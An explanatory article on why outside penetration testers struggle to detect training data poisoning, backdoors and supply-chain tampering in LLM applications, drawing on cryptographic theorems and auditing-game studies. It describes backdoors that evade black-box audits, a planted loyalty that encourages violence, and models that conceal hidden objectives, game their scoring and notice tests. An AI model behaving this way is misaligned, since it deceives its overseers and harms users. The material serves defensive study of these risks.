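# Why training data poisoning and supply-chain compromise are hard to test from outside an AI system

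## What do black-box and grey-box testers have, and what are the two risks?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an unauthorised attacker does. The owner, typically a company paying an outside firm, agrees with the tester on what can be attacked, provides some information and gets a report at the end. Companies have long bought these tests for their websites and networks, and they now also buy them for applications built on large language models. These models write text in response to text, and their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers (often billions) that they learn in training.

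Two risks are hard to test under this arrangement. Training data poisoning is when someone alters the data a model learns from. Supply-chain compromise is when someone tampers with a part that the application's builder got from others. Either can happen months before the tester arrives, on machines the tester never accesses.

### What the tester gets

In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box test adds some inside information, typically API schemas, documentation and login credentials. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Its schema lists the requests it accepts and the fields in each.) A white-box test gives access to the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. None of these tests includes access to the training data by default.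 A developer can publish a model's weights without releasing its training data, so testers need a separate agreement to see the data.

| Item | What it shows | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | How the system answers the requests the tester thought of sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API schemas | Which requests and fields the application accepts | No | Usually | Usually |
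| Login credentials | What an ordinary user can see and do | No | Usually | Usually |
| Component list | Which models, datasets and packages the builder assembled | No | Only if the client supplies one | Only if the client supplies one |
| Training data | What the model learned from | No | No | By separate agreement |
| Weights and activations | The numbers that produce the behaviour | No | No | Yes |

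In practice, the categories are less strict than in the table. *AI cybersecurity review and testing*, an October 2024 guide by the pentester liodeus, describes a mostly black-box job in which the client may add credentials, documentation, a schema or a diagram. Before starting, the tester also asks what type of model it is, which third-party services it involves, and which frameworks and libraries the developers used. The answers help the tester aim the test, but the tester has only the client's word for them. Knowing a library's name also does not give the tester access to the copy that is running.

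Suppose a bank has a support chatbot in its app that answers customers' questions about fees, lost cards and payments. The chatbot looks things up in the bank's help documents and can call a few tools, which are functions that let a model do more than write, such as fetch an account balance. The bank hires a tester and provides an API schema, two customer logins and a list of tool names. With these, the tester can try to get the chatbot to ignore its instructions, or try to use one login to reach the other customer's account. But the materials don't show which model the chatbot uses, where the bank got it, or whether anyone trained it further and on whose text.

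### How the chatbot came to exist

Poisoning can enter as early as data collection, when a developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer may not hold the material itself. *3. Development-time threats*, part of a security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cites the image dataset LAION-400M, which stores web addresses instead of pictures. Whoever controls an address can change the content there after the dataset's compilers have looked at it. A dataset from outside is also part of the developer's supply chain, so supply-chain compromise can enter at the same point.

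In pretraining, the developer's software runs through the text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts it well. Poisoned text affects the model at this stage, and poisoned software could too. External packages often run inside the engineering environment, as OWASP points out, and a malicious one could reach the training data or the weights there. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes a real attack in which developers downloaded a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, from the public package registry PyPI.

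A bank will seldom do either of these steps itself. It may download an open model or pay a vendor to run one; liodeus gives GPT-4 and Claude as examples of vendor-hosted models. This choice determines how much of the model's history is hidden from the bank as well as from the tester. The guide's third type, a predictive model that an organisation trains on its own tables of data, is a different kind of system from a chatbot.

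The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. For the bank, these might be old support conversations, and anyone who can alter them can poison the model a second time. Instead of changing all the weights, the developer may add an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the popular method, and adapters are shared as downloads. In one scenario OWASP describes, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter during production, and the customer then installs the compromised adapter to improve their model.

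Packaging turns the result into something a server can load. The package includes the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads), vocabulary files, configuration and the code that runs the model. OWASP warns that a change to any of these can introduce a malicious action. Checking the weights alone is therefore incomplete. Developers also pass models through shared services that convert them between formats or merge several into one. The security company HiddenLayer published an attack that exploited the conversion step of such a service.

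Serving means running the packaged model on machines that answer requests. The supply chain includes those machines and the software that manages them. In the ShadowRay campaign, for example, attackers are believed to have used five vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework for running AI infrastructure. Poisoning normally can't happen at this stage because training is over, unless the system keeps training on what users send it.

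Each time a customer asks a question, the application searches its retrieval corpus, here the bank's help documents, and inserts the passages it finds into the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights. OWASP applies the same protections to the corpus as to training data, reasoning that both serve to control what the model does. That seems right as advice about protection, but it is useful to distinguish them when testing, because a tester can change a document and look for the effect in the next answer, while a change to training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

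The liodeus guide uses a security framework from Databricks, a data-platform company, that divides an AI system into 12 components with 55 technical risks. Components 1 to 4 cover data operations, 5 to 8 cover model operations, 9 and 10 cover deployment and serving, and 11 and 12 cover the underlying platform. The guide identifies components 9 and 10 as the most relevant to an outside tester, but data collection, pretraining and fine-tuning all fall within the first eight.

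### Poisoned weights and malicious files

Training data poisoning is altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* uses the term for pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embedding data (text that software converts into numerical vectors, for instance to make it searchable by meaning). The effects can be broad and fairly visible, such as worse or toxic answers.

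It can also be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger, activates it. For example, the bank's chatbot might correctly explain how to dispute a card payment, but wrongly tell customers who mention one particular shop that the deadline has passed. Until someone mentions that shop, the chatbot behaves like one without a backdoor. OWASP acknowledges that such a backdoor may be hard to test for and detect.

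Supply-chain compromise is tampering with something the system's builder obtained from others, such as a model file, dataset, software package, adapter or hosted service. The official category also includes problems that need no attacker, such as outdated packages, licensing problems and unclear terms under which an operator may train on an application's data. Anyone can read a vendor's published terms without technical access, so even a black-box tester can check parts of the category.

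The two risks overlap, as OWASP acknowledges. In one scenario from its supply-chain entry, an attacker poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it quietly favour certain companies. This counts as poisoning because of its effect on the model, and as supply-chain compromise because of how it got in. But each risk can also occur alone. A bank employee who tampers with the bank's own chat logs poisons the model without involving a supplier, and a malicious package that steals passwords compromises the supply chain without changing the model's behaviour.

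A bad model file can do harm in two ways. Some files contain commands that run when a program loads them, usually hidden in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. This is ordinary malware, and it acts on the computer whether or not anyone asks the model a question. Poisoned weights are numbers like any other weights. They load normally, and the harm appears in what the model writes or in the tools it calls. A scan for hidden commands won't find poisoned weights because they contain no commands. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" for which static inspection, meaning examination of the file without running it, can offer little assurance.

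An attacker can also corrupt a model's weights without corrupting its training data. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company edited a model's weights directly and published the result on Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, to show how such a model could spread misinformation. An auditor who read every document in the model's training set would have found no sign of the change.

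### The claim that these risks are "less applicable"

In the same guide, liodeus considers which risks in OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* a black-box or grey-box tester can work on. For eight of the ten, the guide describes what to try or look for. Most of these tests involve doing something to the system and watching how it reacts. To test for prompt injection, where crafted input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, the tester writes such instructions and checks whether the model follows them. To test for denial of service, the tester sends heavy requests and checks whether the system slows down.

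The other two risks are training data poisoning and supply-chain compromise, which the guide calls "less applicable". It says that testing them takes deeper insight into the data's origin, the supply chain's contents or the actual parameters, and that testers with "only a few schemas and login credentials" probably can't get these details. The three details are the bottom three rows of the table above. In an earlier step of the guide, liodeus copies fifteen entries from the Databricks framework's lists of serving risks and matches them to the ten OWASP categories where possible. None of the fifteen is matched to training data poisoning or supply-chain compromise.

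This is a working tester's judgement about how to use testing time, not a finding based on an experiment, and "less applicable" does not mean impossible.

Six months later, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) stated the problem more firmly. The paper presents a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that automates more than 40 tests of a language model, in eight groups that include code security, privacy and hallucination. To accept any model, the platform only sends inputs and reads outputs, and it assumes nothing about architecture, tokenizer or training data. In discussing the limits of this design, the paper describes black-box detection of backdoors as "highly challenging". It explains that detection generally requires either statistical anomalies in the model's internal activations or a comparison with datasets known to be clean or compromised. A black-box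 tester has neither, and so cannot tell whether a strange answer was caused by a trigger or by an innocent quirk of wording.

Deniz and colleagues call current detection methods ineffective in this setting, but they did not measure this. Their table of tests totals 208,324 samples and has no row for backdoors, so the remark explains why the platform lacks a backdoor test rather than reporting a failed one. Their claim is also narrower than the one by liodeus, since it covers planted behaviour but not tampered packages or hosting. Still, the security consultant and the platform builders name much the same missing information, even though they do different jobs.

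Anyone who looks up the original claim will find that OWASP's entry numbers vary by edition. In the edition that liodeus used, *LLM05* is the supply-chain entry and LLM03 is training data poisoning. OWASP (2024) dates the next edition, labelled 2025, to November 17, 2024, a few weeks after the guide. That edition widened the poisoning category to "data and model poisoning" and renumbered both entries. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, 2026. An SC Media article produced in partnership with the project lists supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth.

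| Edition | Poisoning | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Used by liodeus, October 2024 | LLM03 | LLM05 |
| 2025 | LLM04 | LLM03 |
| 2026 | LLM05 | LLM04 |

So "LLM04" in a test report, with no year beside it, could mean denial of service, poisoning or supply chain. The descriptions of the risks have changed less than their labels. According to SC Media, the 2026 text still extends the supply chain beyond conventional software to third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, which attackers might poison, tamper with or replace. But the ranking now draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, according to OWASP (2026). That is an improvement for most of the list, but it helps less with these two risks because a record of incidents can only include the compromises that somebody noticed.

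### Already compromised, or open to compromise?

A client who asks for "testing for poisoning" may want to know whether someone has already compromised the system, or whether someone could compromise it now.

The evidence of whether poisoning or compromise has already happened is in the training data, the exact versions of the components and the weights, all of which the bank left out of its package. Both liodeus and Deniz and colleagues are mainly discussing this question, and their pessimism is most convincing here.

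Whether poisoning or compromise could happen now depends on the routes open to an attacker, and a customer can reach some of them. If the bank trains on saved conversations, every customer contributes to the next training set. If a document that a customer uploads can end up among the help documents, a tester with two accounts may be able to show it by planting a harmless made-up fact from one and asking about it from the other. Other routes, such as a supplier's account on a model repository, are out of the tester's reach.

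Answering one question does not answer the other. The bank could close every route and still be running a model that somebody poisoned last year. A tester who finds the upload route open has found a real weakness, but has not learned whether anyone ever used it.

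## Why can't a planted behaviour be found by trying inputs?

A tester who sends a model a large number of inputs and looks for answers that shouldn't be there may still miss a backdoor, because they may never send the input that triggers it. Even if a strange answer appears, the tester may not be able to tell what caused it.

### How many inputs there are to try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one particular sequence of three. There are 100,000³ = 10^15 possible sequences. At 100 queries a second, trying them all would take 10^13 seconds, or about 317,000 years. On average, the tester would find the trigger in half that time, about 158,000 years.

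| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Time to try all at 100 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 17 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 3 years |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 317,000 years |
| 9 tokens | 10^45 | 3 × 10^35 years |

Researchers have planted triggers of about these lengths. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless trigger from pretraining. The trigger is nine tokens of Latin, and it switches the model's output from English to French.

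Even at a million queries a second, the three-token search would take 32 years, and at a hundredth of a cent per query it would cost $100 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises the effect. A sudden switch to French is obvious, but the bank's chatbot from the earlier example gives a wrong deadline only when a customer mentions a certain shop and asks about disputing a payment. The tester would have to combine each candidate phrase with the right question, and trying 100 questions per phrase makes the search 100 times longer. Finding one trigger also doesn't rule out others. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in a model without making each other less effective.

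### Triggers with no fixed wording

The calculation so far is for a fixed string of tokens, the oldest and simplest kind of trigger. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rare words "cf" and "bb" as early examples. It also describes triggers made of an entire prompt, the current year or a future event. A writing style or grammatical pattern can also be a trigger, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). *Lethe* (2025) covers backdoors that respond to the meaning or topic of a message, and classes them as "triggerless" because they need no particular string.

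A tester looking for a fixed string has a list to work through, though it is far too long. A trigger can also be a condition, such as "the customer sounds ready to move to another bank". The tester would first have to think of that condition, and there is no complete list of conditions to draw on. Even then, thousands of sentences fit the description, and no rule generates all of them. An attacker can also combine conditions, for example a complaint about a mortgage from someone who writes formally. Sending every possible message is impractical because there are 10^100 messages of just 20 tokens.

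The tester cannot set some conditions. For example, if the application inserts the current date into the model's input, a tester working in October cannot see how the chatbot would answer in January.

The weakness of triggers based on meaning is that people can hit them by accident, and more often when the condition is common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor activated by messages with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The model wrote these texts itself, so the result doesn't measure how often real users would hit the trigger, but it does suggest that random sampling is a poor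 way to find one.

### What a run of clean answers is worth

If the tester can't try everything, a sample still provides some evidence. Suppose the model gives a bad answer on a fraction p of inputs, and the tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, the tester finds the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

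After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 clean answers in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) expresses the same relationship as the number of queries a tester needs, ln(1/η)/ε, where ε is the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger and η is the chance of missing it that the tester will accept. If one input in a million contains the trigger and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the tester needs about three million queries.

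A rate of 0.1% can still matter, because a chatbot that handles 200,000 conversations a month could give 200 customers a bad answer. That would still be consistent with the test result.

The 3/n bound also holds only if the trials are independent and the checker catches every bad answer. Five rewordings of the same question are not five independent trials. If the checker misses half of the bad answers, the bound doubles, so 3,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

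The larger problem is that the bound only applies to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Suppose the bank's tester takes 3,000 questions at random from last year's customer conversations, and all the answers are fine. This is good evidence about how the system answers the questions ordinary customers asked last year. But an attacker who knows the trigger types it every time, and may get the planted behaviour every time. Testing 3 million ordinary questions instead wouldn't change that.

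The same gap can arise without an attacker. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that engineers test on data with very little snow and then sell to someone who lives where it snows constantly.

Srivastava also calculates how far off a tester's estimate of the harm rate can be. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of the inputs in real use, and the model always does harm when the trigger is present and never otherwise. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. Srivastava's lower bound on the error is (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the trigger's frequency in real use, ε is its frequency in testing, L is the difference in harm with and without the trigger, and m is the number of test inputs. The bound here is about 0.11, so for any method of estimating the harm rate from these tests, there is a case in which the estimate is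 off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

A good tester uses each answer to decide what to try next, rather than only drawing inputs at random. Srivastava covers this case by considering triggers scattered among the possible inputs so that earlier answers give no clue to where the next trigger is. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger, even the cleverest tester has at most a 10% chance of finding one in 1,000 queries. This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Srivastava points out, triggers scattered like this are on average just as rare in real use as in testing, so they do little harm. For a trigger to be rare in every test and common in use, someone has to know something that the tester doesn't. Srivastava uses cryptography to prove that such a secret can keep a clever tester from finding the trigger. Other researchers had proved a closely related result four years earlier.

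### What the cryptographic results prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or refuses applications. The company is malicious and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the decision it wants on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

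A theorem about black-box testing states that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient tester can detect it from the classifier's answers. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every input.

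The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. Accuracy tests therefore give nearly the same result for both classifiers. Someone who sees several triggered inputs still can't make a new one, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. They also show that a trainer can build a network on which the standard method of adjusting weights has no effect, so further training may not remove the backdoor either.

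This theorem implies that an auditor couldn't efficiently find a triggered input, even with a full description of the classifier. But the auditor might notice from that description that the classifier contains a signature check, which the researchers didn't try to hide.

Their separate white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Here, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. The researchers prove this for two simple designs:

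- **Random Fourier features.** This is a method in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers and training sets only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.
- **Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer.** A ReLU is a simple unit that outputs zero for any negative input. The proof assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements.

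In the Fourier case, the attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input.

These designs differ greatly from the model behind a chatbot. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a single-layer network with weights from a known random distribution, so that there is a clear standard for what a model without a backdoor looks like. There is no such standard for a pretrained model.

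Another problem with the Fourier result is that its backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues fix this for a class of deeper networks. Their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The method requires a fixed random first layer, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range.

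Backdoors in language models need a different kind of trigger, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way numbers can. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume a steganographic function, which hides a signal inside ordinary-looking text. They also assume indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, they show how a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights.

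The comparison works only if honest developers also scramble their models before release. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation-based work "far from practical".

| Result | What the auditor sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
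| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Scrambled neural networks; language models with hidden signals in text | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptographic assumptions for the attacker's advantage |

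The black-box theorem for classifiers is the most relevant to an outside tester. It rules out a general method that finds every backdoor from a model's answers alone. It doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are this hard to find.

### Attackers with less control

In all of these results, the attacker trains the model or changes it before handing it over. This fits some supply-chain compromises, such as those by a malicious supplier or by someone who uploads an altered model to a public repository. Someone who only poisons training data has much less control. For example, an attacker who plants text on web pages supplies training examples but doesn't choose the training method, the random numbers or the final weights.

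Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could meet their white-box standard of undetectability, citing earlier detection methods that look for statistical traces of poisoned data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, provides some support for ordinary backdoors, recovering the exact trigger token from the weights in 14 of 14 cases on two small models, although an attacker who trains against the method can defeat it. A tester who only has a login can't look for such traces because they can't see the weights.

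Some side effects of a backdoor show up in the model's answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference, and other trigger words also activated the backdoor.

The tester doesn't always need the exact trigger. If a million of the 10^15 possible three-token sequences set off the behaviour, a random search takes about a billion attempts on average, or four months at 100 queries a second. If each correct token visibly changes the answers even without the other two, the tester can find the tokens one at a time, which takes about 300,000 queries, or 50 minutes at the same rate.

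Those two figures depend on assumptions about how closely an input must match the trigger to set off the backdoor, and an outside tester doesn't know in advance which assumptions hold. An attacker with enough control can also stop the backdoor from responding to near misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers may deliberately train a model this way.

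Knowing the usual kinds of trigger also makes some searches quick. Trying every token on its own takes 17 minutes. If the year is part of the text the tester controls, trying 50 different years with 1,000 questions each takes less than ten minutes. These tests are worth running because a careless attacker may well have used a familiar design. But they only cover the triggers the tester thought of, and an attacker can read the same papers and choose something else.

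*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, using only the model's answers. This may therefore be possible even where finding the backdoor is not. The correct answers must follow a regular mathematical pattern, such as a function that is close to linear, so that the defender can work out the right answer to one question from the answers to others. There is no obvious equivalent for questions about lost cards and disputed payments.

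The defender can also ask an easier question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, instead of judging the whole model in advance. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
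3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, hiding the backdoor would be too easy. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions belong to a class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the much broader class of all programs of moderate size. The defender in this game also has a full description of the model, which the bank's tester lacks.

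### When an odd answer does turn up

Suppose the bank's tester gets lucky, asks about a payment to the right shop and reads that the deadline for disputing it has passed. The tester knows that this is wrong. There are several possible causes:

- Someone poisoned the training data.
- The model made an ordinary mistake, as language models often do with dates and rules.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the application adds to every conversation, contains an old rule about this shop.
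- The application retrieved a help document that is out of date, or that someone has altered.
- A filter, a separate program that checks or changes answers, replaced a correct answer.

All of these can produce the same wrong answer. The tester can repeat the question, because a random slip will often disappear on a second attempt. But a wrong rule in the system prompt and a backdoor will both keep producing the wrong deadline. To tell them apart, someone needs to run the model without the system prompt, the documents and the filter. The bank might be able to do this, but a tester with two customer logins cannot. Even if the wrong answer remains in that run, it could come from an accidental error in the training data rather than a backdoor.

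One case shows how much an investigator can learn with better access. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released openly. The security company gave it 50 coding tasks, each with 121 combinations of background details, such as who the code was for. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

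Without any such details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the figures give about 43%. Each combination produced 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs.

A gap of that size in a single comparison could be luck, since anyone who makes 120 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about six false alarms. The result is more convincing because mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The search was manageable because the researchers had guessed the subject, and politically sensitive topics in China are easy to list.

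CrowdStrike tested the raw model to exclude filters in DeepSeek's app or API, and it chose the system prompt itself. Even with those explanations ruled out, CrowdStrike said that it "lacks sufficient information" to identify the cause. It doubted that the model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model then came to associate certain names with negative behaviour in general. If this is correct, nobody planted the behaviour, even though it looks like a backdoor from outside.

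In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner for models with published weights, Microsoft says that both malicious activity and harmless failures in building a model could produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Finding a phrase that reliably changes a model's answers doesn't prove that someone planted it on purpose. In *Patronus* (2025), a search of deliberately backdoored models also found triggers that the attackers had not intended to plant.

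A tester can also mistake normal behaviour for planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers had secretly trained to favour a particular person or organisation. When auditors knew what to look for, they saw the behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but a model of the same size without this training gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

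## What happened when auditors had only inputs and outputs?

Researchers measure how often auditors miss a planted behaviour by running auditing games. One group trains a model to misbehave, and other people, or a program, then try to discover what the first group did. The first group knows the answer, so it can count the misses, which nobody can do for a model from an unknown supplier.

Later training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, which makes the results of these games matter more. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, backdoors can persist through safety training, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Training a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour can even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. So if a vendor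 tells the bank that it safety-trained a downloaded model, the bank still doesn't know whether an older backdoor is gone.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then ran an auditing game with human teams. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger recount that methods that read the model's internal activations could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

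Researchers also use agents as auditors. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing its next step and using tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent had much more than inputs and outputs to work with, because it had tools for chatting, analysing data and reading the model's internals. It still usually failed, solving the same game in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when it pooled many runs.

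### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors neither weights nor training data. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly published chat model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wants to take drastic action that would help one particular politician, and the assistant encourages it, even if it involves violence. In others, the user isn't extreme or supports a different politician, and the assistant refuses.

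Training on the refusals kept the models' behaviour narrow. In new conversations, it appeared about 70% of the time when both the politician and the user's intentions matched, but at most 2.5% of the time when the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% with another politician.

The researchers then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty:

- asking about it directly;
- writing the start of the model's answer, so that it has to continue a confession (called prefilling);
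- doing the same inside a pretend private notepad;
- giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Only the first of these works with an ordinary customer login. The others usually need an API that gives more direct control over the model, so the bank's tester could not have done everything these auditors did.

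For each technique, they wrote ten prompts and sent each three times, for 30 replies per technique and 150 per model. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge. A reply counted only if it revealed the right politician, condition and behaviour.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B: successes out of 150 | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
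| The condition, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

At the third level, the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour but still never elicited it. Knowing the politician's name helped, but even then no technique succeeded in more than 5 of its 30 replies (17%), and neither kind of prefilling succeeded on any of the three models.

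No successes in 150 replies is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2%, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. The real upper limit is higher because ten prompts sent three times each are not 30 independent attempts. A more persistent auditor might have found something.

However, the table overstates how well a real auditor would do, because the researchers could check each apparent confession against the loyalty they had planted. An automated judge flagged 106 replies across all the models, and the researchers rejected 35 of them, for example because the model had made up a different loyalty. A real auditor wouldn't know what had been planted, so they would have no way to tell which of the 106 replies were true.

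The attack also worked when most of the training data was harmless. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data was poisoned. They kept the amount of poisoned data about the same and added ordinary conversations. The planted behaviour still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of matching conversations. But when the auditor knew the politician's identity, the five techniques succeeded once in 150 replies on each of the first two models and never on the third.

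An attacker who stops training early might be easier to catch. For comparison, the researchers planted a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence. The model learned to respond to the trigger perfectly in fewer than 900 examples. But after about 1,000 examples, it also gave the planted reply to 21% of inputs without the trigger, which a tester asking ordinary questions would soon notice. After 16,000 examples, that rate had fallen to 1%.

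### Automated conversations

Single prompts may be a poor way to bring out a behaviour that depends on what a user gradually reveals. Petri, a free tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models through whole conversations instead. The person running it writes seed instructions, which briefly describe what to look for or what situation to create. An auditor model then talks to the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, set the system prompt, invent tools and their results, go back to an earlier point, or prefill an answer. A judge model scores the transcripts.

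In its first published use, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and brought out behaviours such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute and has more than 170 seed instructions.

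Lamerton and Roger ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level of information. At the first four levels, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for untrained ones. Even when Petri's instructions gave both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. These rates were well below the 70% in the researchers' own test conversations. On the three models with diluted poison, the behaviour appeared in 3 of 60 conversations.

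One reason for the low rates may be that the condition included signs that the situation was real rather than a researcher's test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic, because models can notice that they are being tested. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the rates were also low because their training produced an especially narrow behaviour. They expect that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable, so the low rates are partly due to a weak attack.

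The smallest untrained model looked loyal more often than the model with the planted loyalty, so the auditor also needs to know how often a normal model would behave this way.

### Trying every combination

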